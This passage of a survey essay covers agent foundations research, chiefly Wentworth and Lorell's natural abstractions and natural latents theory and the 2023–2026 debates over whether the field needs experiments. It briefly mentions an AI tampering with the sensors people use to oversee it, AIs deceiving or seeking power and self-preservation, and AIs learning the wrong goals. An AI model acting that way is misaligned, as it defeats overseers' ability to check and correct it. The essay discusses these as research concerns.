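Kosoy's agenda takes on agents, beliefs and goals together. Wentworth also started from broad questions about agency, but he increasingly focused on just one, how minds get high-level concepts from low-level facts. In 2022 the description of his AXRP episode called his plan "understanding agency via natural abstractions". By the end of 2023 he had a more specific use for the theory. In *The Plan − 2023 Version*, Wentworth (2023) wants researchers to understand agency and abstraction well enough to do interpretability that keeps working on new kinds of system. They would then search an AI's own concepts for one that would make a good goal, and redirect the AI towards it.

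### Reading an AI's concepts

Wentworth calls the last step "retargeting the search". It assumes that an advanced AI will contain a general procedure for finding plans, which takes a goal much as a car's navigation system takes a destination. Shah seriously doubted that the first transformative AIs would have an explicit goal that anyone could replace this way. Wentworth doesn't rely entirely on this assumption, because he looks for "robust bottlenecks", subproblems that block many different alignment plans. He expects a theory of abstraction to improve interpretability even if AIs have no such procedure.

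Wentworth's argument for theory starts from a weakness in existing tools. One technique finds a simple component of a network's weights that seems to represent a concept, then edits it. He says these components inevitably turn out to be "polysemantic", meaning each responds to several unrelated things. If a component responded to both bridges and signatures, editing it to change how the AI treats bridges would also change how it treats signatures.

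Wentworth thinks researchers have chosen the wrong units for studying neural networks, which may be why many people conclude that networks are hopelessly complicated. Researchers study neurons, or directions in the space of a network's activity, because these are easy to measure, but the network's concepts may not correspond to them. A poor choice of model can make something simple look complicated. For example, a decision tree that can only compare one coordinate at a time with a fixed number needs more than 100 branches to reproduce the rule "x is greater than y" on a grid of 100 by 100 points.

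He argues that to find better units, researchers have to learn what structure the environment contains and how training copies it into a network. They also need a reliable way to represent the human side of the translation. Labelling part of a network "tree" helps only if what that part tracks matches what people mean by the word, including in untested situations.

Wentworth still wanted to understand agency, but he thought the problem of abstraction was blocking progress. For example, a program that finds self-copying things, such as bacteria, in a simulation of physics needs a definition of "copy", because no copy matches the original atom for atom. He guessed that defining "copy" was about 80 percent of the problem. He had also tried a more direct approach, in which he took the equations biologists use for E. coli's movement and searched them for a simple probabilistic model of the world.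 The results were extremely unstable because the equations didn't determine a single answer. He concluded that his definition had left something out, perhaps the requirement that the variables in an agent's model correspond to things around it.

That failure is useful evidence that an obvious definition of a world model is incomplete. It doesn't show that a complete theory of abstraction has to come first, because a narrower fix might have been enough for bacteria.

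### Nine claims in one hypothesis

The programme depends on the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that many different minds in the same environment will form much the same high-level concepts. In *Natural Abstractions* (2023), Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan split it into nine claims and checked their understanding with Wentworth.

One background claim is that good summaries of the universe are possible, and hardly anyone disputes a weak form of it. An engineer can predict what a computer will do from the voltages on its chips without tracking its electrons, or can treat the chips as logic circuits and ignore the exact voltages.

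Four more make up the "universality hypothesis":

- Most cognitive systems learn some part of the same, relatively small stock of abstractions.
- These abstractions are roughly discrete. A gear's temperature and its speed of rotation are natural, but an arbitrary blend of the two is not.
- Any general-purpose mind can learn the others' abstractions, as someone who has never seen snow can pick up the concept from a few examples.
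- Humans and machine learning models both use natural abstractions.

The other four make up the "redundant information hypothesis", which says what natural abstractions are mathematically:

- They depend only on information that many parts of a system carry. Any small patch of a gear, for instance, reveals how fast the whole gear is turning.
- Mathematicians can define this redundancy precisely, in one of two proposed ways.
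- Most information in the universe is not redundant.
- This is because influences travel locally, and noise and chaos destroy most of the information on the way.

Wentworth's standard example of chaos is a gas in a box. *The Plan − 2025 Update* (Wentworth, 2025) explains that each collision multiplies any error in an observer's knowledge of the molecules' velocities. If each collision multiplied the error by ten, an error of one part in a billion would grow as large as the velocities after nine collisions. The observer can soon predict nothing about the motion beyond what follows from the gas's total energy, its volume and the number of molecules. The same is true of a superintelligence, since it can't measure a real gas perfectly either.

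One critic pointed out that in 1600 nobody had a correct formal concept of pressure, temperature or entropy, although human brains were the same as today. The natural abstraction hypothesis is only that general minds can learn such concepts, so this doesn't refute it. But an advanced AI might use natural abstractions that people haven't learned yet, and its developers would then struggle to recognize them.

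### What had been proved by March 2023

When Jenner and colleagues compared these claims with the published mathematics, they found much less support than a casual reader might expect.

| Claim | Support from theorems |
|---|---|
| Many systems learn the same abstractions | None |
| Abstractions are roughly discrete | None, since the mathematics treated all redundant information as a single block |
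| Abstractions depend only on redundant information | Informal arguments that two other plausible definitions lead to the same place |
| Most information is not redundant | None on how small the redundant part is |
| Noise destroys most information over distance | A theorem about infinitely long chains |

The last row refers to Wentworth's "telephone theorem", named after the children's game. It concerns a chain of variables in which each depends only on the one before, so information about the start can only shrink along the way. The theorem shows that whatever survives in the limit must be something that distant links pass on without loss. Suppose each link accidentally flips a bit 1 percent of the time. After k links, the chance that the bit is still correct is

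½ + ½ × 0.98^k.

The probability that the bit still matches the original is 91 percent after 10 links and practically 50 percent after 500. If every link copied the bit perfectly, it would survive forever.

Jenner and colleagues wrote out a full proof of the theorem, but objected that useful abstractions exist at finite distances. A gear's speed matters to someone standing beside it, but information about that speed is lost in noise long before it reaches another galaxy. In the example, the bit is still very useful after 10 links, although no information about it survives in the limit of infinitely many links.

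They also completed the proof of a second theorem, which shows that if a few numbers can summarize a system and its parts are only sparsely connected, most of those parts must follow a comparatively simple kind of probability distribution. Wentworth had hoped to connect this theorem to natural abstractions, and his 2022 update had mentioned a proof. But he told Jenner and colleagues that the proof was wrong and that the claim itself had an 80 percent chance of being false. They did not accept his earlier estimate that 80 percent of the core theory was settled.

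They also object that two minds can hold the same information in forms that neither could translate. The number 3,233 determines its prime factors, 53 and 61, so in information theory someone who knows the product also has the factors. But if the primes are hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a practical way to find them on an ordinary computer. An AI's concepts could determine human ones in this sense and still be unreadable.

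The definitions also depend on how researchers divide a system into variables. Suppose two particles are centred on either 10 or −10, with one particle a unit to the right of the centre and the other a unit to the left. Their possible positions are then (11, 9), (9, 11), (−9, −11) and (−11, −9). Each position determines the other, so if all four cases are equally likely, the positions share two bits of information. But researchers can also describe the same system by its centre and by which particle is on the right. These two variables are independent, so they share no information. Physicists often use both kinds of description.

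Wentworth agreed with much of the critique. He said he had spent the previous month mainly on the problem of representation and had also been working on finite systems, and he admitted he had been overexcited when he called one claim about low-dimensional summaries basically proven. He disagreed about the choice of variables. He argued that the universe strongly favours some divisions over others because physical influences are local, and that it makes no sense to mix the states of distant patches. One critic replied that describing many particles by their centre of mass and their distances from it seemed perfectly reasonable. They didn't settle the point, which matters because later versions of the theory still start from a division that someone has to supply.

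Jenner and colleagues were also worried that there had been no major experiment almost two years after Wentworth announced a project to test the hypothesis. Wentworth replied that he had run some simple checks on networks that read handwritten digits, and that he was trying to find the right definitions quickly before making them rigorous. Kosoy, reviewing the critique, thought the programme needed learning theory, because the abstractions minds share must depend on which ones they can learn from limited data and computation.

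Jenner and colleagues found Wentworth's argument that abstraction has to come first plausible, but they compared the situation to probability theory. Probability theory formally rests on measure theory, yet people can do a great deal of useful probability without knowing measure theory.

### The two conditions on a natural latent

In *Natural Latents: The Math* (2023), Wentworth and Lorell published a definition that covered finite systems and allowed for approximation, and they refined it over the next two years. A latent variable is a quantity in someone's model that they don't observe directly but use to explain what they do observe. For someone watching a coin land, the coin's bias is a latent variable.

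In the version given by Wentworth and Lorell (2025) in *Natural Latents*, a latent Λ is natural over two observed things, X₁ and X₂, if it meets two conditions. Under mediation, X₁ and X₂ are independent once Λ is known:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).

Under redundancy, either one alone is nearly enough to determine Λ:

H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε,

where H(Λ | X) is the average uncertainty about Λ, in bits, that remains after seeing X, and ε is a small error. In a gas at equilibrium, two well-separated chunks have the same temperature, so a thermometer in either chunk will reveal it. Once an observer knows the temperature, the details of one chunk reveal almost nothing more about the other.

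Now suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches. Mediation holds exactly, because the flips are independent once the bias is known. Redundancy depends on the size of the batches. The typical error in estimating a bias p from n flips is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

For a roughly fair coin and 10,000 flips per batch, this is 0.5/100 = 0.005, so the two batches give nearly the same estimate. With 10 flips per batch, it is about 0.16. One batch might then give an estimate of 0.4 and the other 0.7, so neither determines the bias and redundancy fails. *Natural Latents: The Math* notes that no good natural latent exists when there are only two flips in total.

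Even large batches are not completely redundant. A second batch of equal size narrows the estimate by a factor of about √2, which adds roughly half a bit of information however large the batches are. If all biases were equally likely beforehand, a first batch of 10,000 flips provides about 6 bits about the bias, so the extra half bit is minor. A first batch of 10 provides only 1.2 bits, and a second adds 0.4. No batch can fully determine the coin's exact bias either, because it has infinitely many digits. Strictly, then, only coarser facts, such as whether the bias is above one half, come close to meeting the 2025 condition.

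It is easy to choose the wrong latent, such as the exact share of heads across all the flips, which is almost the same number as the unknown bias. The exact share isn't a natural latent because knowing it makes the flips depend on one another. If 503 of 1,000 flips were heads, and 502 of the first 999 were, the last flip must have been heads. The tiny remaining uncertainty about the bias keeps the flips independent.

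### When one mind's concept determines another's

Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but explain them with different latents. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure, without knowing which latent Bob uses, that hers is a function of his, meaning that anyone who knew the value of his could in principle work out hers. They show that if both latents satisfy mediation, she can be sure exactly when hers also satisfies redundancy.

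To see why redundancy is enough, suppose Alice can read her latent off either X₁ or X₂, and hold Bob's latent fixed. Bob's latent mediates between X₁ and X₂, so they are now independent, and so are Alice's two readings. But her readings always agree, and two independent quantities can always agree only if both are constant. Fixing Bob's latent therefore also fixes Alice's. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives a shorter algebraic proof of this step.

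Redundancy is also necessary, because Bob may use the whole of X₁ as his latent. Once X₁ is known, it has no variation left to correlate with X₂, so mediation holds trivially. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁. Bob could equally have used X₂, so Alice's latent must also be a function of X₂. If Alice and Bob both choose natural latents, each latent determines the other.

An earlier argument, *Minimal motivation of natural latents*, guaranteed only that Alice's latent was a function of Bob's plus some unrelated random noise. The 2025 result removes the noise by requiring each part to determine the latent. It also allows for error:

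H(Alice's latent | Bob's latent) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red,

where ε_med measures how far Bob's latent falls short of making the parts independent, and ε_red how far Alice's falls short of redundancy.

Wentworth and Lorell work this out for a coin flipped in two batches of 1,000, with every bias equally likely. Bob's latent is the bias, which mediates exactly, so ε_med is 0. Alice's latent is whether heads or tails came up more often in the first batch. The second batch nearly always has the same majority unless the bias is very close to one half, and the average uncertainty about Alice's latent given the second batch is 0.058 bits. Bob's latent therefore determines Alice's to within about 0.12 bits, roughly equivalent to a 1.6 percent chance of being wrong about a yes-or-no question.

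The bound gets worse as the number of observed parts grows, so it helps to group them, for instance by treating 1,000 rolls of a die as two batches of 500.

This is an advance on the theory of early 2023 because it applies to finite systems and covers any latent Bob might use that explains everything X₁ and X₂ have in common. But that condition is demanding, and if Bob's latent misses part of what connects X₁ and X₂, it may not determine Alice's. Alice and Bob must also agree on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂, and one of the unsettled objections in 2023 was about that division.

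The approximate version relaxes mediation and redundancy, but the theorem as stated still requires Alice and Bob to make identical predictions about X₁ and X₂. They may disagree about everything else. A superhuman AI would presumably predict many things better than people do, and the theorem doesn't directly cover human concepts in those areas. The problem of large primes also remains, because the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could find or compute the function from Bob's latent to Alice's.

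A latent can also meet the conditions without being a concept that people would recognize. A reader pointed out that a completely arbitrary quantity counted as a natural latent in one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples. They replied that they thought of natural latents as a foundation for building richer structures, closer to everyday concepts.

### An image editor and other attempts

The 2023 plan had aimed for a "grand theorem" that would join two lines of research, one on finding natural abstractions in the environment and one on finding the units in which trained systems store what they learn. The theorem would show that these abstractions and units tend to match. Researchers could then train a network on an environment and read off the environment's natural abstractions from particular places inside the network. Wentworth called the hypothetical instrument for doing this a "pragmascope",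 and it would do much the same job as the thermometer he had imagined in 2021.

Wentworth and Lorell first tried to go straight from natural latents to a product. Wentworth (2024) reports in *The Plan − 2024 Update* that they spent three to four months trying to build an image editor on top of an existing image generator. Users would change latents inside the network and see a natural change in the picture, such as one person's head moving. To save time, they tried the easiest and crudest method at every step. The editor didn't work very well, and they learned so little from the project that they came to consider it "a pretty major mistake".

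Wentworth said that an earlier experiment on a small digit-reading network had gone about as well, but there he had been content to move anything in any natural way. The editor relied on so many shortcuts that nobody could tell whether the theory or the implementation was at fault. Its failure is therefore only weak evidence against the theory, and the project couldn't provide the practical confirmation he had wanted.

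They then spent several weeks applying natural latents to fluid mechanics. They hoped eventually to build a simulator that would automatically choose which large-scale quantities to track, which human experts now do by hand. By the end of 2024 this work hadn't produced anything notable, and they had gone back to image generators.

Several readers asked why they didn't study language models. Wentworth answered that he cared about physical things such as dogs and people, and that patterns in pixels have a simpler relationship to those things than patterns in words do. One reader found this odd, since text is already organized around human concepts while images are messy. Wentworth mainly wanted to understand the step from raw data to concepts, which text skips.

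Their theoretical work went better. By the end of 2024 they had extended natural latents to an idealized reasoner that, like AIXI, considers every possible program. They also wanted to prove that whenever a noisy natural latent exists, a noise-free one exists too, which would be useful because the noisy kind is easier to test for in data. But a supporting result turned out to be wrong. Lorell found numerical counterexamples to the most general replacement they had in mind, and they could prove only a narrower one, which they hoped would rescue the argument. A reader who spent a week looking for counterexamples to the original claim found none.

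In 2021 Wentworth gave his plan a better than even chance. By the end of 2024 he put the chance of a good outcome below 50 percent, because he no longer expected the field to settle soon on a shared framework that would speed up everyone's work.

A year later, Wentworth called natural latents a "major foothold" on the problem and said he and Lorell were now mainly looking for the next one. Natural latents specify what information a high-level description must contain, but not how to represent it. For example, they might identify pressure, volume and temperature as the right quantities for describing a gas without supplying the gas law that connects them. Wentworth also didn't know how to generate a realistic low-level state from a high-level summary. He understood even less about the other half of the grand theorem, which concerns how structure in the environment ends up inside a network.

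One commenter objected that the plan would fail even if the theory succeeded. Energy is a property of a gas, the commenter argued, but "love" and "humour" may be natural only to minds built like human ones, so developers might find no suitable goal among an AI's concepts. In the 2023 plan, Wentworth expected networks to learn roughly human concepts, but he gave only about a 10 percent chance that rewarding good behaviour and fixing problems as they appeared would make an AI pursue the right ones. His main worry, as in his 2022 essays, was that human raters make systematic mistakes.

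### Whether trained models share concepts

Besides theorems, Wentworth and Lorell offer empirical evidence for the claim that minds converge. Their 2025 paper argues that babies must have sorted out most of the possible meanings of a word before they hear it, because they can learn it from a handful of examples. Researchers have found many human-recognizable features inside neural networks, and engineers can sometimes merge separately trained networks or graft parts of one onto another. Wentworth and Lorell also cite a 2024 study by Huh and three colleagues, which they take to suggest that modern networks largely converge on common internal representations.

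Jenner and colleagues had found the evidence more mixed in 2023. Image-recognition networks often develop similar circuits and learn to classify examples in a similar order. But an early study by Li and colleagues found several features that appeared in one network and not in others. McCoy, Min and Linzen trained the language model BERT several times and found that the copies handled new tasks differently. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda found that networks trained on a problem from abstract algebra learned different representations in different orders, even when they had the same architecture and saw the data in the same order.

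In animal brains, too, broad principles seem to recur more reliably than details. Flies, pigeons, turtles and macaques all have neurons that respond to lines at particular angles. But only some species arrange these neurons in pinwheels, and reptiles have a distinctive three-layered cortex.

AI models may also converge partly for reasons that wouldn't apply to every mind. Developers train many of them on similar data with similar methods, and language models learn from text that already expresses human concepts. A stronger test would compare systems that differ in both design and data sources. Even then, agreement about trees or dogs would be weak evidence of agreement about the value-laden concepts developers would most want to find.

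None of this directly tests the conditions of the 2025 theorem. A score for the similarity of two networks doesn't show whether a feature satisfies redundancy or mediation. The colour of a bicycle, one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, nearly satisfies redundancy, because you can tell the colour from almost any small patch of its paint. The theorem then implies that a second network must also encode the colour if it makes the same predictions and its internal variables explain everything the patches have in common. To check this, researchers would have to measure how strongly the patches still depend on each other once the second network's variables are known. If little dependence remained, they could look for the colour in those variables and measure how hard it is to read.

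## Disputes over method and evidence, 2023 to 2026

Researchers can't use Wentworth and Lorell's theorem to learn about a particular trained network until someone makes the right measurements on it. Many researchers outside agent foundations think theorists should have started with such measurements. Several theorists reply that they shouldn't be asked for experiments, at least for now. Since 2023 the two sides have argued publicly about this and about how to tell whether agent foundations research is making progress.

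### Mathematics for the later problems

In *A Defense of Work on Mathematical AI Safety*, David Manheim (2023) called Yudkowsky's view that too little time remained for agent foundations to matter premature. He argued that prosaic methods and good policy might keep AI in check for a decade or even two, but would fail against strongly superhuman systems. He also thought that moving people and money elsewhere would gain little, since research on language models was no longer badly short of funds and a good mathematician isn't necessarily a good machine learning engineer. Foundational work could also help prosaic researchers by identifying problems for them to study.

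One reader complained that Manheim had given no examples of this help, and thought people doubted agent foundations because they couldn't picture concretely how it would make a big difference. Manheim replied that much interpretability research looks for signs of deception, a danger theorists had described years earlier, and that research on AIs that learn the wrong goal grew out of thinking about Goodhart's law. A critic answered that in both cases careful thinking had later influenced experiments, but that the thinking hadn't been mathematical. Manheim thought the critic defined "mathematical" too narrowly. The critic has the stronger argument, because someone can value those early warnings and still see no reason to fund theorems.

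Manheim also considered the research unlikely to make AI more capable. A sympathetic reader was less sure, and had kept several ideas private for over a year out of concern that they might. A theory of what limits a planning program may help someone build a better one.

In the same discussion, a mathematician working in another part of AI safety gave a different defence, suggesting that alignment problems may come in waves and that solving one wave only leads to the next. In this picture, stopping language models from giving offensive answers belongs to the first wave. People can see a wave or two beyond that, but their intuitions about later ones are probably worth little.

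Invented figures show why this matters for deciding what to work on. Suppose there are six waves, and people have a 90 percent chance of solving each of the first three but only a 30 percent chance for each of the last three. The chance of getting through them all is

0.9³ × 0.3³ ≈ 2 percent.

Raising the early odds to 95 percent barely changes the total. If theory could raise the later odds to 60 percent, the total would be about 16 percent.

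Whether theory could do that is a separate question. The mathematician compared agent foundations to quantum mechanics, which physicists needed once they reached scales where intuition failed. But those physicists could keep the mathematics that fitted their measurements, such as the particular colours of light that hot hydrogen gives off, whereas nobody has measurements from the fifth wave.

Another participant disagreed with the comparison for a different reason, saying that agent foundations is mainly about agents that exist today. These include people and animals, and also markets, large organizations and language models, which behave like agents to some degree. Theorists study ideal agents mostly because the mathematics for messier ones doesn't exist yet. This defence is more demanding than the mathematician's, because a theory about existing agents can be wrong about them.

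In November 2023, several researchers held a written dialogue about the field's future. One proposed that alignment should be the reason for studying agents but not part of the subject. Most climate scientists enter their field to limit the harm from climate change, but their daily work is to understand the climate, and their journals don't reject papers for failing to reduce emissions. Theorists would likewise ask how stable a system's goals are, how easily someone could replace them, and whether a system can optimize hard within set limits. A neighbouring field would study what humans want. Theorists would still check occasionally that their problems mattered for safety.

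The proposal frees theorists from justifying each lemma by its effect on human survival. But climate scientists also have more than a century of temperature records, which a bad model will eventually fail to match. Without a similar check, researchers could keep proving valid theorems from a bad theory of agents for years.

### Under the streetlight

Wentworth thought the larger danger was that researchers would work on easy problems instead of the ones that needed solving. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, which he published in December 2024 and called a postmortem, he compared most alignment researchers to the drunk in the old joke who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

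Wentworth blamed selection first. In his example, Alice spends a few months on how to get an AI to report what it knows, correctly realizes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to policy work. Bob studies debate, a scheme in which AIs argue against each other in front of a human judge. He soon gets modest results, so he stays, and funders keep paying him. Suppose 50 newcomers choose hard problems and 50 choose easy ones, and each round of funding keeps 20 percent of the first group and 80 percent of the second. After three rounds, about 26 people are working on easy problems and probably nobody is working on hard ones. Wentworth acknowledged that this would happen even if the easy problems were the right ones to work on.

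He also described a reflex, using the example of Carol, who is studying the same problem as Alice. Carol notices that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. She wonders for a few seconds how anyone could manage without reliable sensors, sees no way to begin, and goes back to something easier. She later justifies this, perhaps by saying that her work will help with near-term systems and those systems will solve the rest.

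Wentworth's remedy was to recruit people with roughly the technical skill of a physicist a few years past a doctorate. He thought effective altruism student clubs, which supplied many newcomers, mostly attracted ordinary science undergraduates who weren't ready for the hard problems. He wanted the recruits to form a largely separate community, and cited the theory conference ILIAD as a small start.

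Wentworth apologized for being unfair but declined to defend his premise that most of the field was looking in the wrong place. He referred readers to earlier essays, including Soares's verdicts on other people's plans. One reader replied that if Wentworth was right, he should be able to convince the reader's friends that their projects were doomed, and the reader was fairly sure he couldn't. Wentworth had said that a researcher argued out of one rationalization would promptly find another. This makes his diagnosis hard to test, because a good reason for working on an easy problem looks the same as a rationalization.

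A later reviewer of the postmortem thought that much of what Wentworth condemned was sensible attention to what people can solve, and said he was wrong about the technical background of people in one of the main training programmes. Another commenter thought interpretability was in the same position as GPT-2, an early language model best known for a made-up news story about unicorns. When GPT-2 appeared, nobody could tell whether writing that story was a step toward AGI or an amusing dead end.

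The most awkward reply came from Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who had helped organize ILIAD. He believed in mathematical research and thought it neglected, but he found it silly to dismiss all other work and feared that doing so would make theory harder to promote. He admitted that theory might arrive too late or fail to deliver, and he expected any success to come through engaging with fairly mundane work on real systems. He quoted the researcher Adam Shai, who thought that people who reject the mainstream approach should show that theirs works better, partly to avoid fooling themselves with beautiful ideas.

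Others agreed with much of Wentworth's complaint. One pointed out that prosaic research had become far less neglected, so an extra person would add more to theoretical work. Another thought that when MIRI declared defeat, many people concluded that any approach like MIRI's was doomed.

### The wrong kind of data

In the discussion of Oldenziel's reply, one participant gave a more specific reason to doubt current experiments, arguing that interpretability and neuroscience describe minds in terms that leave out what the thoughts are about. The participant compared this to studying a computer's operating system by watching the electrical charges in its memory. In a sense this data would leave nothing out, but it is far easier to learn how an operating system does things like share the processor among programs by reading code that refers to programs and processors. Similarly, nobody would learn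 arithmetic by studying a calculator's transistors.

Another participant replied with the example of heredity. People had always noticed that children resemble their parents, but explaining the resemblance required genes, and a careful classification of noses and eyebrows would not have been enough. The first participant agreed that the discovery of genes was important, but said biologists still had to work out how to describe bodily features and how they develop.

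Neither mentioned Gregor Mendel, whose work is relevant to the dispute. He crossed pea plants, counted the offspring, and found ratios close to three to one in the second generation. From these ratios he inferred hidden units of inheritance without ever seeing a gene. He needed data, but data about visible traits were enough, so he didn't have to begin at the lowest level. If agency is similar, theorists may be right to complain about which experiments people run and still need some of their own.

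### Altair's case for doing without experiments

In August 2025, Alex Altair of the mathematical research group Dovetail published *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science* on LessWrong. He wrote that scientists look for a theory that explains what they observe, while mathematicians derive theorems from axioms that needn't describe anything real. He said he was trying to understand a real phenomenon, but almost entirely through mathematics. He compared being asked what experiments he planned to being asked why he hadn't soldered a prototype. His work consisted of reading textbooks, pacing around thinking, and trying to prove things, and he had never thought he needed an experiment.

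He gave several reasons. Agency is "substrate-independent", meaning it doesn't depend on what an agent is made of. The powerful agents he cares about don't exist yet and would be too dangerous to build for an experiment, and he didn't think present models displayed the phenomenon he was trying to understand. He also thought AI reverses the usual scientific problem. A chemist sees what substances do and has to find the laws behind it. With AI, people already know the laws, because they wrote the learning algorithms, and want to know what will follow from them, such as how many systems will come to seek power or self-preservation as a means to other goals. He believed the answers were already contained in what people know.

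His model was computability theory. In 1936 Alan Turing proved a result whose modern form is that no program can determine for every program whether it will eventually stop. If such a checker existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code. The program would loop forever if the checker predicted that it would stop, and stop if the checker predicted that it would loop, so the checker would be wrong either way. This holds for silicon computers, vacuum-tube computers, and a clerk with a pencil, and no experiment on any of them would add to the proof.

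Altair accepted that thought alone isn't always enough. He doubted that Archimedes could have invented computability theory, because nothing in his life would have suggested the idea of a computing machine. But he thought that people in Charles Babbage's time could have done it if they had needed to, without knowing about transistors. He added that theorists had worked out much of quantum computing before anyone built a quantum computer. He wrote that researchers today have as much experience of agents as Turing had of computation.

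He also cited cosmologists, who can't rerun the Big Bang, and nuclear physicists, whose first reactions and detonations mostly worked. These are poor examples for his purpose. Cosmologists test their theories against a great deal of observation, and nuclear physicists succeeded early because they had already experimented on the parts, measuring how uranium absorbs neutrons before they built a reactor.

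### Theories nobody remembers

The longest reply on LessWrong came from a now-anonymous critic who described themselves as an outsider to AI safety. The critic argued that people find out through experiments whether a mathematical framework describes anything. For every simplified model that captures a complicated system, the critic said, a huge number of similar-looking models don't, and you can't tell them apart by their elegance.

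According to the critic, admirers of mathematics miss this because they hear only about the successes. If mathematicians had developed 10,000 elegant structures and 10 of them described the world, a reader of popular science would hear about those 10 and conclude that elegance is an excellent guide, although it had worked one time in a thousand.

The critic also thought that Altair could test a theory on people, who are generally intelligent and sometimes behave like agents, and on present AI models, which are very cheap to experiment on. If a theory of agency has no implications for either, the critic saw no reason to trust it about the first powerful AI, which Soares himself expects to be a mess with no cleanly separated goal. Importantly, researchers also don't know how far any of these systems are agents.

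Another reader, aysja, answered that many of science's most basic concepts came from this kind of thinking, including Einstein's thought experiments about simultaneity, Galileo's idea of instantaneous velocity, and Schrödinger's prediction that genes would turn out to be an "aperiodic crystal". Most experiments also produce nothing useful, and a success rate doesn't measure how much the successes are worth. In the invented example, if each useful structure were worth 10,000 times the effort of developing one, the whole program would be worth ten times the effort put into it.

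The critic replied that these ideas had succeeded only because scientists later tested them, fixed the flawed ones and threw out the rest. That is too strong for Turing's theorem but fair for most of aysja's examples, in which scientists arrived at a concept by thinking and then confirmed it by observation. Schrödinger's phrase suggested what to look for, but scientists needed chemistry and X-ray photographs to establish that DNA was the molecule and how it was built. Aysja's arithmetic also assumes that someone can eventually pick out the ten structures that work.

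Altair then explained that by experiments he had meant only things like training a neural network on his computer, and that he worried constantly about whether his assumptions matched reality. He said that after a little over three years he had no theory that made strong claims, so he had nothing to test yet, and he wouldn't be surprised if developing one took a few more years. Once he had a theory, he would look for ways to apply it. He told another reader that he wanted it to make testable predictions about present and near-future systems.

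This is a considerable concession, because Altair's essay had treated present models as irrelevant to his research. If the finished theory will make predictions about them, it could fail when tested on them. He and the critic still disagree about when to start testing. Altair thinks an experiment is pointless before there is a claim to check, while the critic thinks that waiting that long may mean spending years on the wrong mathematics.

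### Predictions and reference classes

That last reply was to a reader, Nate Showell, who had compared agent foundations to string theory. He argued that string theorists study energies far beyond any experiment, that agent foundations researchers reason about idealized superintelligences, and that both use what already exists mainly as something to fit their theories to. Altair thought this misdescribed most of agent foundations.

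Cole Wyeth had predicted that language models would approximate AIXI's method of prediction, which favours shorter programs, when continuing a given sequence without extra training for the task. He reported that experiments on data generated by random programs seemed to support this. He also mentioned a result by Peter Bloem, which he hadn't yet studied, in which training a model on similar artificial data improved its later predictions of ordinary text. Wyeth called the connection very loose. His prediction is still what Showell had asked for, because it came from theory and the models' behaviour could have contradicted it. But it concerns how systems predict, and the disputes about alignment are mostly about their goals.

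Mateusz Bagiński found Altair's comparison with computability persuasive, but said agency might instead belong with complex systems such as organisms and cities. Researchers can prove some neat results about these systems, but much of their behavior can't be worked out by any shortcut and has to be observed or simulated. He gave the example of Kleiber's law, which says that an animal's energy use grows roughly as the ¾ power of its mass. Biologists discovered this surprising pattern by measuring animals, which gave theorists something specific to explain. Decades later, Geoffrey West and colleagues derived it from the branching networks that carry supplies through a body.

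Richard Ngo also changed his mind on this question. The critic had quoted an old exchange in which Ngo discussed two imaginary groups of early astronomers. One group insists that planets follow a simple rule and wrongly decides that the rule is a circle. The other thinks nature is too complicated for simple rules. The first group's successors eventually discover how planets move. Ngo had answered that looking for simple rules works for planets, but that people studying happiness or start-up companies do better by trial and error, and that intelligence might be more like those subjects. He now wrote that his position had changed dramatically, and that researchers should treat even sociology and ethics much more as they treat physics. He gave no new evidence there, so the change mainly shows that informed people can revise their views on this question substantially without an experiment to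 settle it.

That November, a reader published a longer response to Altair's essay, *Agent Foundations: Paradigmatizing in Math and Science* (2025). The reader thought that distinguishing induction from deduction would clarify the discussion. In those terms, Altair believes that people have already done enough induction about agents and that the remaining work is mostly deduction.

### A paradigm or a refutation

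In June 2026, Fernand0's series of short posts, *Toward a paradigm for agent foundations*, rejected the view that agent foundations (AF) needs empirical grounding. One post is titled *"AF needs empirical grounding" is a meaningless valley of compromise*. Fernand0 argued that if future textbooks include a self-contained network of concepts and proofs about agency, the field needs experiments no more than computability theory needs computers. If they don't, Fernand0 argued, there is no field to ground, and experimenters should study whatever is left once the confusion clears.

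Fernand0 listed several ways the field might not be a real field. It might be meaningless, or it might be a bundle of unrelated problems, as if someone around 1800 had looked for a single explanation of why the sky and lapis lazuli are blue and why German Romantic poets used blue as a symbol of death. The concept of agency might also make sense only within some larger theory, and change whenever that theory changed. It is also unclear how much content the concept has without the particulars, since some concepts, such as number, have a rich general theory and others, such as house, have nothing comparable.

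One reader objected that a theory could be valid without experiments but would not help with alignment unless it described the AI systems people actually have. The reply was that theorists might come to understand some agents that are simpler in structure but more powerful, and use them to protect against the messy ones. Similarly, chemists can't analyse every compound, but they know enough to make useful materials.

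In *Bunk in AF*, a companion post, Fernand0 warned that apparent agreement about agent foundations may mean little. In the post's example, Alice believes in the field and Bob doesn't, but both accept that it contains a lot of bunk, some of which would be worth more as experimental research. Alice expects failed attempts in any young subject and wants to clear them out, while Bob wants to rescue the few valuable pieces and drop the rest.

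The argument about textbooks is sound as a description of the finished subject, but it doesn't rule out data helping people get there. Carl Friedrich Gauss counted primes in tables and guessed that near a large number n, about one number in every ln n is prime. Mathematicians proved a precise version about a century later without using his tables. Numerical evidence also helped in agent foundations, where Lorell's counterexamples ruled out a conjecture about natural latents. A call for "more empirical grounding" is coherent if it means more checks of this kind while the definitions are still uncertain.

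A related post, *Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations*, considers whether there is no such field. It is marked as incoherent because it is in the middle of a major revision, so its argument may change. Its author complains that nobody has shown the goal to be impossible, and that people just fail and give up. Immanuel Kant, by contrast, argued that God's existence cannot be proved. He sorted every concept of God into three levels by how much each assumes about the universe, and argued that the concept does not contain enough to support a proof at any level. A critic of agent foundations could try to do the same with agency.

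Nobody has produced such a refutation, and the post only begins to list the levels. A refutation would be worth having because it would give theorists a reason to stop other than the deadline, which was the main reason MIRI gave. A failed attempt might show at which level a theory could succeed.

### Borrowed formality

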